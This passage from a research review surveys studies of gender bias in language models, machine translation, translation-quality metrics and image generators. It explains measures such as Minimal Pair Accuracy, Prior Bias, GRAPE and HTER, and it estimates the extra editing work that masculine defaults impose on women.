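If the two distances are 0.35 and 0.50, the score is −0.15, which means the words are closer to those for requested women. In all three models, the words for unrequested people were closer to those for requested people of the same gender. If the models described men and women alike, unrequested women and men would have about the same score, but the difference was statistically significant in every model. On average, the words became more typical of each gender between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, even as women became more common.

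Words for empathy, care and appearance were more often typical of women. Words for family were more often typical of men, which reverses the usual stereotype. The researchers sorted the words into these categories themselves, and another team might have categorized them differently. In a later version of the study, Mickel and colleagues grouped the words automatically, and some groups still matched stereotypes of women as compassionate and empathetic.

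This is the closest study to a replication of *Marked Personas*, and it supports the finding that models describe men and women differently. It provides little evidence about which gender is the default. If anything, the default subject of these biographies was a woman, and the descriptions contained stereotypes.

### Asking in a different way

Small changes to a prompt can alter all of these results. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models with prompts about physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt was an instruction or plain text to continue, and whether it mentioned gender. For example, they changed "The word that immediately comes to mind" to "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind".

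They then compared the probabilities of *he*, *she* and *they* after two versions of a prompt. The size of the shift is half the sum of the absolute differences:

shift = ½ × (|Δ*he*| + |Δ*she*| + |Δ*they*|)

If *he* falls from 60% to 30%, *she* stays at 30% and *they* rises from 10% to 40%, the shift is 0.3. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the two versions have no pronoun in common. Most models had an average shift of about 0.5, and mentioning gender usually changed the pronouns more than adding an instruction did.

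Mentioning gender or adding an instruction consistently made *they* more likely and *he* less likely, while the effect on *she* varied by model. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two existing tests of bias, the scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned to respond differently to text that looks like a bias test, but they don't claim that the models know they are being tested. Part of the change may occur simply because asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different question from asking for a word.

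An earlier comparison shows how much results can depend on the task. Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 45 jobs in four ways. The models filled a gap with a pronoun, chose the likelier of two complete sentences, continued an unfinished sentence or suggested first names. The table shows the share of women in the models' answers for a job in which half of American workers are women, estimated from the straight lines that the researchers fitted to their results.

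| Model | Fill a gap | Choose a sentence | Continue a sentence | Suggest names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 77% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 85% | 40% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

All four models preferred "he" for a job split evenly between men and women when they had to supply the pronoun, as we would expect from a masculine default. But they all preferred "she" when choosing between a sentence with "he" and one with "she". A researcher who used only one of these tasks could have reported a strong bias in either direction, depending on the task.

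These findings weaken some of the evidence in this section more than the rest. Fulgu and Capraro asked for a gender, and van der Linden and colleagues included a gender field in every profile, so their figures may not apply to prompts that don't mention gender. The same limit applies to *Marked Personas*, although Mickel and colleagues found similar differences in description without naming a gender. Spillner, Chen and Mickel and their colleagues all found more women than men when prompts didn't mention gender. Mentioning gender therefore doesn't fully explain the surplus of women in stories about jobs, although requests about jobs may still resemble familiar bias tests.

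The animal stories are less exposed to this problem. Their prompt did not mention gender, and its only instruction was to complete the line, which would if anything have made "he" less likely. But Finkley and colleagues used only one story opening, and a different one could change how often the models write "it" or "he". The 41% is therefore less certain than the finding that feminine animals were rare, which held in all six models and all four settings.

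## Why does machine translation turn neutral words into masculine ones?

Many languages require a gender where the source sentence gives none, and translation systems usually choose the masculine, which is the more common form in their training text. They often use the masculine even when the source sentence identifies a woman.

The English sentence "The doctor is happy" doesn't specify the doctor's gender. An Italian translator has to choose between *contento* and *contenta* for "happy", and usually between a masculine and a feminine noun for "doctor". If the source language is genderless, like Basque, even a later pronoun would not reveal the doctor's gender. A system can sometimes avoid the choice by offering both translations or using neutral wording, but most give a single, gendered translation.

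Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2014, when the historian of science Londa Schiebinger pointed out that translation tools often defaulted to masculine pronouns. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies on the topic and concluded that there is no simple technical fix, although early researchers had hoped for a quick solution.

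### Missing cues and ignored cues

A masculine translation is an error if the English says "she". If the English doesn't indicate gender, neither Italian form is wrong, so a default becomes visible only across many sentences. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) counted these two cases separately in *ConGA*. They translated real English sentences into Italian with TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, and mBART, an older translation model. A linguist then marked the people whose gender was clear from the English and the Italian words that showed a gender.

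| Person in the English sentence | Form in the Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender not stated | masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Gender not stated | feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Woman | feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Woman | masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Man | masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Man | feminine | 0 | 2 |

When the models gave a gender to someone whose gender was unspecified, they used the masculine in 86% to 88% of cases. Their translations contradicted a gender cue less often, and when they did, the person was almost always a woman. TowerInstruct translated 7% of the women as men, and mBART 22%.

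For nearly 500 other people, the linguist found no corresponding Italian word that showed a gender. Italian speakers often leave out subject pronouns, and adjectives such as *sensibile* ("sensitive") have one form for both genders. A translation into Italian therefore has to specify gender less often than tests built around job titles suggest.

TowerInstruct translated "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice" using the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *bravo* for "nice", although both words describe the same person. It seems to have chosen a gender for each word separately.

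### A doctor, a nurse and a pronoun

Most research on ignored cues uses WinoMT, a test introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019). It has 3,888 English sentences from two existing collections, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation should contain *la doctora*.

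A program translates the test sentences, finds the word in each translation that corresponds to "doctor" and identifies its gender from its ending or article. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which this gender matches the pronoun. The program's gender labels matched those of native speakers 87% of the time, while the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

In 2019, Google Translate chose the right gender in 64% of sentences translated into French, 53% into Spanish and 40% into Italian. The three other commercial systems had similar problems. Nearly all did better with men than with women, and all did better when the person's gender matched the stereotype for the job.

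These accuracies are hard to interpret because a system can get the right answer without using the pronoun. Half of the WinoMT sentences fit a stereotype, so a system that ignored the pronouns and made every nurse a woman and every doctor a man would get that half right. A system that always used the masculine would also score about 50%. Google's 53% for Spanish therefore doesn't show whether it used the pronouns at all.

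The system translated "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" with *el panadero*, a male baker, but then used *ella* ("she"), so it had processed the pronoun without applying it to the noun. When Stanovsky and colleagues changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", the translation became *la panadera bonita*. Adding "pretty" to all the women and "handsome" to all the men raised the Spanish accuracy from 53% to 64%. Apparently, a stereotyped adjective beside the noun influenced the system more than a pronoun later in the sentence.

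### He, she and they

To rule out lucky answers, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, arranged WinoMT sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun. A pair counts as correct only if the system gets both sentences right:

Minimal Pair Accuracy = pairs with both genders correct / all pairs

This measures whether a system uses a cue. To find out what it does without one, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, replaced the pronouns with *they*. If *M* of the resulting translations have a masculine noun and *F* a feminine one, then

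masculine Prior Bias = *M* / (*M* + *F*)

The formula leaves out translations in which the program cannot detect a gender.

Consider the sentence "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books," along with its versions with "he knows" and "they know". In Italian, a librarian is *la bibliotecaria* if a woman and *il bibliotecario* if a man. Three imaginary systems might translate the word as follows:

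| System | "she" | "he" | "they" | Accuracy | Pair correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | *bibliotecario* | *bibliotecario* | *bibliotecario* | 1 of 2 | no |
| Follows the stereotype | *bibliotecaria* | *bibliotecaria* | *bibliotecaria* | 1 of 2 | no |
| Uses the pronoun | *bibliotecaria* | *bibliotecario* | either | 2 of 2 | yes |

The first two systems have the same accuracy, and neither gets the pair right. These systems differ only on the sentence with "they", which adds one to *M* for the first system and one to *F* for the second. The third system could still translate every "they" as masculine, so a system can use cues perfectly and still have a strong default.

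People associate about half of the jobs in WinoMT with women. A system that followed only stereotypes would therefore have a masculine Prior Bias of around 50%, and a figure well above that suggests a masculine default.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Manna and colleagues applied both measures to English-to-Italian translations by three related models. The first, Llama 2, is a general-purpose language model. A separate team trained it further on multilingual text and translations to make TowerBase, then instruction-tuned TowerBase on translation tasks to make TowerInstruct.

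| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine Prior Bias | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |
| Minimal Pair Accuracy | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy, all sentences | 48.9% | 47.4% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy, sentences about men | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy, sentences about women | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |

Llama 2 got the gender right in almost half of the sentences but used the pronoun consistently in only about one pair in eight. Further training on translations did not change that share, but instruction tuning nearly tripled it.

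Most of TowerInstruct's improvement on sentences about women must have come from using the word "she" in the source sentence. Compared with Llama 2, its accuracy rose by 29 points for women, but its feminine share on the "they" sentences rose by only 10. A general shift toward feminine forms therefore explains only a small part of the change. Such a shift may be why TowerInstruct did worse than the other two models on sentences about men, where its accuracy was 8 points lower than Llama 2's.

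The improvement was greatest for jobs that people associate with men. Manna and colleagues' breakdown of the correct pairs implies that Llama 2 got both versions right in about 19% of pairs about female-stereotyped jobs and 7% of pairs about male-stereotyped ones, compared with 37% and 36% for TowerInstruct. Before instruction tuning, the model never translated "mechanic" as *la meccanica*, even when the pronoun was "she". This word may be especially difficult because *la meccanica* also means the science of mechanics.

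The older mBART, which Manna and colleagues had tested in their 2025 study, got 38.5% of pairs right, slightly more than TowerInstruct. A large general-purpose language model is therefore not necessarily better at this task than a smaller model built for translation. But Llama 2 and the Tower models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, and most people use commercial systems.

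### Google Translate, Claude and GPT-5

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, had Google Translate, Claude 3.5 and four open models translate 9,805 short English texts into French and Greek. The texts cover 436 occupations and don't indicate the worker's gender. On average, the systems kept the gender open in fewer than 15% of cases.

The researchers compared the remaining translations with a reference share of men, either 50% or the share in labour statistics. If *p* is the share of masculine translations and *r* is the reference share, their measure is

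GRAPE = (*p* − *r*) / *r*

A score of 0 means the system matched the reference, and 1 means it used masculine forms twice as often as the reference. With 50% as the reference, Google Translate scored 0.92 in French and 0.97 in Greek, which correspond to 96% and 98.5% masculine translations. According to the labour statistics, men would make up only about 51% of these workers in France and 57% in Greece.

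To separate the masculine default from stereotypes, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues grouped jobs by how masculine or feminine people rated them. The table converts the study's scores into the share of masculine translations.

| Jobs | Google, French | Google, Greek | Claude 3.5, French | Claude 3.5, Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 98% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Neutral | 97.5% | 99.5% | 93% | 97.5% |
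| Stereotypically female | 54.5% | 73% | 38.5% | 48% |

The two systems treated neutral jobs almost exactly like male ones, and feminine forms were common only for jobs stereotyped as female. If the systems had only followed stereotypes, they would have made about half of the workers in neutral jobs masculine. The stereotype ratings come from a 1975 study, so some jobs may be in the wrong group today, but that could hardly produce figures so close to 100%.

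For an average of 293 of the 436 occupations, a system used the same gender in every text. Greedy decoding may have contributed, since it can make a system with a slight preference for the masculine use it every time.

More recent models show the same preference. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) adapted WinoMT to Basque. Basque pronouns have no gender, so sentences that had differed only in "he" or "she" became identical, which left 1,827 sentences. Fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate, translated these into Spanish, and 14 of them also translated them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms in each language it translated into.

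Housekeepers had the highest GRAPE score. In the Basque Country 96.5% of them are women, yet the average score of 23.4 for Spanish implies that about 85% of the translations were masculine. The size of the score is misleading because its maximum is (1 − *r*) / *r*, where *r* is the proportion of men in the job. This maximum is almost 28 for housekeepers but only 1 for a job split evenly between men and women. A job's GRAPE ranking therefore depends partly on how few men do it.

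The systems differed in how closely their translations followed the Basque labour market. For translations into Spanish, the correlation between a job's share of women and its share of feminine forms was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Nurse* was the only job that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine forms.

Murillo and colleagues also tested translation into Basque, where the system rarely has to express gender. They made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and compared how well the system translated each version. Most differences were small and not statistically significant.

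Labour statistics are a questionable standard for the translations into Spanish, French and Greek. The comparison treats every masculine noun as a claim that the worker is a man, even though the traditional rule allows the masculine for a person of unknown gender. A human translator who followed that rule might produce similar figures, and neither study had translators work on the same texts. But many of the texts describe one particular person, such as a professor who gave a lecture to a packed auditorium. Readers are more likely to take the masculine to mean a man in such a text than in a sentence about professors in general.

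### When the noun itself is feminine

A German job title usually shows the person's gender. *Die Managerin* can only mean a woman, so the translator does not need a pronoun to tell. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) tested six systems on 288 German sentences containing such nouns, half about men and half about women. Google Translate nevertheless turned *die Managerin* into *el gerente*, the masculine Spanish word for manager.

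Google Translate chose the right gender in 67% of the sentences in Spanish and 52% in Italian. DeepL reached 83% and 62%, and GPT-4o mini reached 96% and 76%. All six systems were more accurate for men on average, but the gap was smallest for GPT-4o mini. The true accuracies may be higher, because Kappl counted a translation as wrong when her program could not identify its gender.

Kappl attributes the errors to the models and their training data, since the German is unambiguous. The errors could also come from translating through English, as some services have done. *Die Managerin* would become "the manager", losing its feminine ending before the translation into Spanish. Her experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a user has to correct the result by hand, and *What the Harm?* (2024) examines how much work that takes.

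### Does the model attend to "she"?

A model might translate a job title as masculine despite the word "she" because it never connects the pronoun with the title, or because it makes the connection but still chooses the masculine form. Manna and colleagues looked for evidence in the models' attention weights. While processing one word, a model gives a weight to each word it can draw on, and words with higher weights contribute more to the result. The weights add up to 1. Each layer of the model has many components, called heads, that compute separate sets of weights in parallel.

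The 2025 study examined mBART and two other models built for translation. Its sentences averaged about 13 words, so an attention head that spread its weight evenly would give each word about 0.08. In each model, at least one head gave the pronoun noticeably more than that when processing the job title. In two of the three models, attention to feminine pronouns was concentrated in a few heads, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more spread out. This fits the earlier finding by Jumelet and colleagues that a model predicted "he" by default and "she" only when the sentence contained evidence for it.

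In the 2026 study, two attention heads in the fifteenth layer stood out. When Llama 2 wrote the Italian job title, these heads gave a feminine pronoun attention weights of 0.11 and 0.12. The weights rose to 0.17 and 0.16 in TowerBase, and to 0.19 and 0.16 in TowerInstruct. When the models translated the word for the other person in the sentence, the weights were at most 0.04, so these heads connected the pronoun with the right person.

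Most of the increase therefore came with TowerBase, which used pronouns no better than Llama 2. Manna and colleagues suggest that further training on translations taught the model to find the cue, and instruction tuning then taught it to use that cue.

The evidence for this is limited because it covers attention only in pairs that the model translated correctly. TowerBase translated about one pair in eight correctly, and its attention in the others could have been quite different. Attention weights also don't prove that a word influenced the translation. A more direct test would be to change what the model computes from the pronoun and check whether the job title's gender changes.

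### Scores that prefer the masculine

Quality estimation metrics are programs that score a translation without comparing it to a human one. Developers often use the scores to choose training data and to pick the best of several candidate translations. If the scores favour masculine forms, new systems can come to favour them too.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 metrics of translation quality on pairs of professional translations that differed only in gender. The English sources left the gender open, so both versions were correct and should have scored the same. The feminine versions scored lower for most metrics and languages. Most metrics also scored gender-neutral translations lower than gendered ones.

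The differences are usually small. For translations into French, *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios of 0.98 for the metric COMETKiwi 22, 0.97 for the newer MetricX 24 XL and 0.90 for COMETKiwi 23 XL. For German, all three ratios were above 0.99.

The metrics also respond to stereotypes. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested ten metrics at the 2025 WMT conference on machine translation, using 33 language pairs. In the ten jobs where the masculine had the largest advantage, including ships' engineers and plumbers, that advantage averaged 15% to 18% of each metric's range. In the ten jobs at the other end, including midwives and child care workers, the feminine had an advantage of only 1% to 7%. If stereotypes were the only cause, the two advantages should have been about equal.

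Even a small difference in scores matters when developers discard every translation that scores below a threshold. In Zaranis and colleagues' English–Italian data, a typical threshold on one metric kept 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the feminine ones. At those rates, a collection with four masculine translations for every feminine one would have almost five for every feminine one after filtering.

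It is less clear how much this affects finished systems. The Tower developers filtered training data with such a metric, but TowerBase's masculine Prior Bias was almost identical to Llama 2's. Any effect of the filtering was too small for that test to detect.

Zaranis and colleagues also had TowerInstruct produce 50 candidate translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose one. They measured the balance of gendered forms on a scale where 0 means equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms and negative values mean more masculine ones. TowerInstruct scored −45.7 when it took the most likely words, −46.8 when COMETKiwi 22 was used to choose the translation, and −43.5 when the larger COMETKiwi 23 XXL was used.

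Both changes are small compared with the model's own bias towards masculine forms. The second is surprising, because COMETKiwi 23 XXL had given masculine forms a larger advantage than COMETKiwi 22 did when scoring the professional translations. But the candidates differed in many ways besides gender, so a metric's scores for two sentences that differ only in gender do not reliably predict which candidate it will select.

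## What do masculine defaults cost the people who use these systems?

Women lose time to masculine defaults in machine translation. When 88 people corrected Google Translate's output, they spent about twice as long making it fit a woman as making it fit a man. Masculine wording can also lead readers to picture fewer women, and children may hear stories with hardly any female animals. The evidence is less direct for image generation, recruitment and chat than for translation.

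### Correcting each translation twice

The participants in *What the Harm?* corrected translations from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. Their instructions were to fix essential errors and make every reference to the person either feminine or masculine. This imitates the work of someone who translates their own biography or CV. Two people edited each translation, one making it feminine and the other masculine, so nobody saw the same sentence twice.

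The researchers ran six experiments with 250 sentences each. Some came from Wikipedia biographies, with a gender cue ("She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore") or without one ("Hatoyama worked as assistant professor"). Others came from TED talks in which speakers refer to themselves ("I immediately began to doubt myself").

To measure the amount of editing, the researchers used an edit rate called HTER:

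edit rate = 100 × number of edits / number of words in the corrected translation

Replacing, adding or deleting a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a group of words. In an invented example, a system with a masculine default translates "I am an experienced translator and I was born in Rome" into Italian as *Sono un traduttore esperto e sono nato a Roma*. A man can use this as it is, but a woman has to replace four of the nine words to get *Sono una traduttrice esperta e sono nata a Roma*, an edit rate of 44%.

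In the table, each pair of figures gives the result for a woman first and for a man second.

| Experiment | Time (hours:minutes) | Edit rate | Sentences changed, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies with a gender cue | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.17 / 5.16 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, TED talks | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.07 / 3.16 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, biographies without a cue | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.51 / 5.47 | 243 / 70 |
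| Spanish, biographies without a cue | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.88 / 5.76 | 242 / 93 |
| German, biographies without a cue | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.62 / 2.54 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, biographies without a cue, students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.18 / 1.79 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | 2:27 / 1:08 | 12.74 / 3.98 | 221 / 64 |

The average time is 35 seconds per sentence for a woman and 16 seconds for a man. The paper's summary reports four times as much editing for women as for men, but the average edit rates give a ratio of 3.2. The figure of four may come from averaging the ratios from the six experiments, which gives 3.9. That method gives a lot of weight to the German translators and the students, who made very few edits for men.

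The gap was smallest when the English sentence stated the person's gender, but the feminine versions still took 36% longer. Where the English gave no cue, the Italian translations averaged 17 words, and a correct translation had about 2.4 words that showed gender. Changing only those words would give an edit rate of 14. The median edit rate was 14.3 for the feminine versions and 0 for the masculine ones, so Google Translate seems to have made nearly every gendered word in a typical sentence masculine.

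The gap was much wider in percentage terms for the students than for professionals editing the same kind of text, but almost the same in absolute terms, at about 1 hour 40 minutes and 11 points on the edit rate. The students mostly ignored errors unrelated to gender, so they had little to edit in the masculine versions, which inflated their percentage gap. The absolute gap is therefore a better measure of the extra work the default causes.

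The recorded times leave out the time participants spent reading sentences they didn't change, which counted as zero seconds. On average, participants left 186 masculine sentences unchanged but only 29 feminine ones, so the omission shortens the masculine total much more. If reading and approving each of these sentences took ten seconds, the totals would be about 2 hours 32 minutes for the feminine sentences and 1 hour 39 minutes for the masculine ones. Editing for a woman would then take 1.5 times as long as editing for a man, rather than 2.2 times.

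### Who pays for the extra edits?

The researchers also used the three Italian experiments with professionals to estimate the cost of paying a translator to correct the machine output. They assumed a full translation rate of €0.09 per word. Under one published price scheme, the translator gets 35% of the full rate if the edit rate is below 10, and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. The average edit rate was 10.92 for feminine translations and 4.60 for masculine ones, so correcting about 5,600 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine, 14% more than the €177.30 in the masculine.

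This estimate depends heavily on the threshold at 10. In two of the three experiments, the feminine edit rate was just above 8, so those texts would have cost the same for either gender if priced separately. Many clients instead pay a fixed price per word of the original. Both versions would then cost €177.30, and the translator would do the additional work unpaid.

### Do bias scores predict the work?

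Researchers usually measure gender bias in translation with automatic scores, but these scores predicted editing effort poorly. One common score, BLEU, compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a human translation. For each sentence, the researchers calculated how much better the output matched a masculine human translation than a feminine one. They compared this difference with the difference in editing effort.

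BLEU scores had a correlation of −0.19 with the edit rate and −0.18 with time. Both correlations are negative because a higher BLEU score is better, while a higher edit rate or a longer time is worse. The correlations were weak, so the scores accounted for less than 4% of the variation in editing effort. The edit rate and time were more closely related to each other, with a correlation of 0.54.

Some of this weakness may come from noise. BLEU's developers designed it for whole collections of text, and it is unreliable for single sentences. Different people also edited the feminine and masculine versions, so differences in their editing habits add to the variation. Automatic scores might still show which of two systems causes more work overall, but an experiment that uses only Google Translate cannot test that.

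### Would a newer system need less correction?

The study covers one system, and the researchers chose sentences whose translations had to express someone's gender. A manual or a weather report would need far fewer corrections. The participants also knew which gender to look for. Someone who knows little Italian might overlook the masculine *nato* in their own biography, which would save time but leave the error in place.

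Language models would probably reduce the extra work but not remove it, because the instruction-tuned model that Manna and colleagues tested still chose the masculine about three quarters of the time when the English gave no gender cue. Features that rewrite a translation in another gender may also help. *The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple among the companies that have added them.

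People who use gender-inclusive forms may have the most to correct, although the editing experiments did not include them. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested language models on English–French examples, each with masculine, feminine and inclusive versions. The models' BLEU scores were highest on the masculine versions and lowest on the inclusive ones, but these scores are a poor guide to how long the corrections would take.

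A later user study, *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether translations get the message across. In it, 174 English speakers recorded short requests, such as booking a taxi or describing symptoms to a pharmacist. One of four recent speech-translation systems translated each request into Portuguese, and a Portuguese speaker answered questions about it. The English speaker then learned which answers were wrong and rated the translation's usability from 1 to 5.

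Women did not consistently give lower ratings than men. Men's ratings were similar among white Americans, Black Americans and native Hindi speakers, while women's ranged from 4.18 among white Americans to 3.69 among Hindi speakers. But the questions concerned details such as names and quantities, and nobody had to correct the translations, so a system could do well on this test and still call every woman *cansado* ("tired", masculine).

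### Pictures from masculine nouns

Image generators can make a grammatical default visible, because a picture of a person usually looks like either a man or a woman. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro with 200 nouns from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They put each noun into prompts for a portrait of one person and compared the images with those from English and Chinese translations. Three other models classified the people in the 28,800 images as male or female, and at least two had to agree.

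Masculine nouns produced men in 73% of the pictures, compared with 22% for the English translations, an average increase of 51 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant in all 15 combinations of language and image generator. It was largest for Flux, with 75.5 points in Spanish, and smallest for DALL-E 3.

Feminine nouns had much less effect, raising the share of women from about 35% in English to 38%. (The paper's summary gives 28% for English, but the detailed results average 35%.) The difference was significant in seven of the 15 combinations, and in three of those seven the feminine noun produced fewer women. Storme found a similar asymmetry among French readers.

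Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers have already corrected some of the bias in English, which would leave less room for feminine nouns to raise the share of women above the English level. Feminine nouns raised that share by 18 points compared with Chinese, which has had less of this attention. They could not test the explanation directly.

The 51-point rise probably overstates the effect of ordinary masculine generics. Saeed and colleagues chose nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype and that have no counterpart in the other gender. The masculine nouns therefore described ideas people associate with women, which helps explain why the English prompts produced so few men. An English prompt with a word like "engineer" may already produce mostly men, so the share of men would have much less room to rise.

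Some of the translations differ in meaning. German *der Wildfang* can be any boisterous child, but the English counterpart, "tomboy", is a girl. French *un commérage* is a piece of gossip, not a person. The prompts also repeated the noun's gender in other words, such as *un seul* ("a single") and *engagé* ("engaged"), so the increase is not due to the noun alone.

Saeed and colleagues describe an earlier study that is closer to everyday use, in which Friedrich and colleagues (2024) tested 150 occupations in nine languages. Prompts such as *der Arzt* ("the doctor") produced male-looking faces in more than 80% of cases. A user who wants a picture of a woman can ask for one and needs few extra attempts. The default matters more when people have no preference and publish the first picture they get, because their audience then sees mostly men.

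### Job advertisements and CVs

In recruitment, a masculine default could keep someone from getting a job. If a model writes a job advertisement in the masculine, women may feel less welcome, or recruiters may see them as less suitable. Psychologists have tested how such wording affects people, but they used texts they had written themselves rather than texts written by a model.

Stout and Dasgupta (2011), in *When He Doesn't Mean You*, put women through a mock job interview. Some heard a job description that used "he" for employees in general, and others heard "he or she" or neutral wording. Women who heard "he" felt more excluded, were less motivated to pursue the job and expected to identify with it less.

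Wording can also affect how people judge applicants. Horvath and Sczesny (2016), in *Reducing Women's Lack of Fit with Leadership Positions?*, had participants assess candidates for jobs advertised in German. When a high-status leadership job had a masculine title, participants judged women a worse fit than men, though equally competent. Adding "(m/f)" to the masculine title did not remove the difference, but using a pair of masculine and feminine titles did. The result agrees with the Spanish experiment described earlier, in which people chose a woman's picture least often after reading a masculine profile.

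These experiments are good evidence that wording can affect how women feel about a job and how others see them. They do not show how many women would decide against applying for a real job, where salary and location also matter.

No one has tested whether masculine generics in job advertisements written by language models affect who applies. Doyen and Todirascu counted masculine generics in models' answers to everyday requests, but job advertisements have their own conventions, such as "(m/w/d)" after a German title or "H/F" after a French one, and a model may have learned to copy them. To test the effect directly, researchers could ask models for advertisements in German or French, show job seekers these and gender-fair versions, and record who applies.

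A default could also affect software that matches CVs to vacancies. An employer might search for an *ingeniero*, the masculine Spanish word for an engineer, using a program that ranks CVs by how similar their vectors are to the search term's. A woman who calls herself *ingeniera* could then rank below a man with a similar CV who uses the employer's word. Klein and colleagues' Dutch model gave job titles with a feminine suffix noticeably different vectors. Whether the difference would change a ranking depends on the software and on how much a single word counts in a long CV.

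Existing evidence on CV screening concerns applicants' names. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, cites a University of Washington study of three language models and nine occupations. The models selected men's and women's names at equal rates in only ten of 27 tests (37%). This is a serious problem for applicants, but it differs from a masculine default because a name already suggests the applicant's gender, so the model has little need to assume one.

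### "Maybe we could draft an email together?"

Dunham's article is mainly about a Johns Hopkins University study of how chatbots respond to different styles of writing. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles.

Van Koevering and Field gave two versions of their prompts to GPT-4 and to versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct. The woman-associated style generally led to plainer and less formal replies, most clearly for emails and job applications.

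Here the models replied differently depending on how users wrote, whereas a masculine default gives every user the same masculine word. The replies did not have to contain a masculine form, and a man who hedges would also get the plainer one. Adding an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name made virtually no difference.

The differences were also small. The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs and adverbs. Replacing one word in a hundred from the second group with one from the first adds a point. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 after the woman-associated prompts and 63.1 after the direct ones, a gap equivalent to replacing about three words in a hundred.

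The models may have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering told Dunham that mirroring accounted for "a third or less" of the effect, but that figure is the share of the variation among all replies explained by prompt complexity, and replies vary for many reasons besides the style of the request. If formality scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, a three-point gap between two equal groups would account for only about 3.5% of the variation. Mirroring could therefore explain very little of the variation and still cause the whole gap.

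The rewritten requests were not very natural. One asked for help to "sort of polish up" a cover letter and added the tag questions "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" People rated the realism of the woman-associated versions at 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones. Tag questions appear in fewer than 1% of the real prompts that Van Koevering and Field checked. A woman's ordinary request would probably make less difference than these did. The study also did not compare requests that women and men had written themselves.

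It is also unclear whether the plainer replies would harm anyone at work. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of documents on how competent the writer seemed. It chose the document from the direct prompt 25 times and the other one 11 times, and rated 67 pairs as ties. On how powerful the writer seemed, it favored the direct prompt 39 to 34. No human colleagues rated the documents, however, and a plain email may also be easier to read.

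### When model text becomes training text

The harm to users could grow if developers train new models on text generated by older models. A masculine default would then pass from one model to the next, perhaps becoming stronger each time. Whether it becomes stronger depends on how the models' output differs from their training text.

Suppose that people use the masculine in a share *h* of cases and that models write a fraction *f* of the next training text. If the current model learned from text with a masculine share of *p* and writes the masculine in a share *g*(*p*) of cases, the new masculine share is

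*p*′ = (1 − *f*) × *h* + *f* × *g*(*p*)

In the earlier example of *étudiants* and *étudiantes*, *h* was 70%. A model that exactly reproduces the proportions in its training text also uses the masculine 70% of the time, so the share never changes, however much of the text comes from models. A temperature of 0.5 raises the model's share to 84%. If models write 30% of the new training text, the masculine share in that text rises to 74% in the first round. It settles at about 76% after a few more rounds, because the human text in each round still has a masculine share of 70%.

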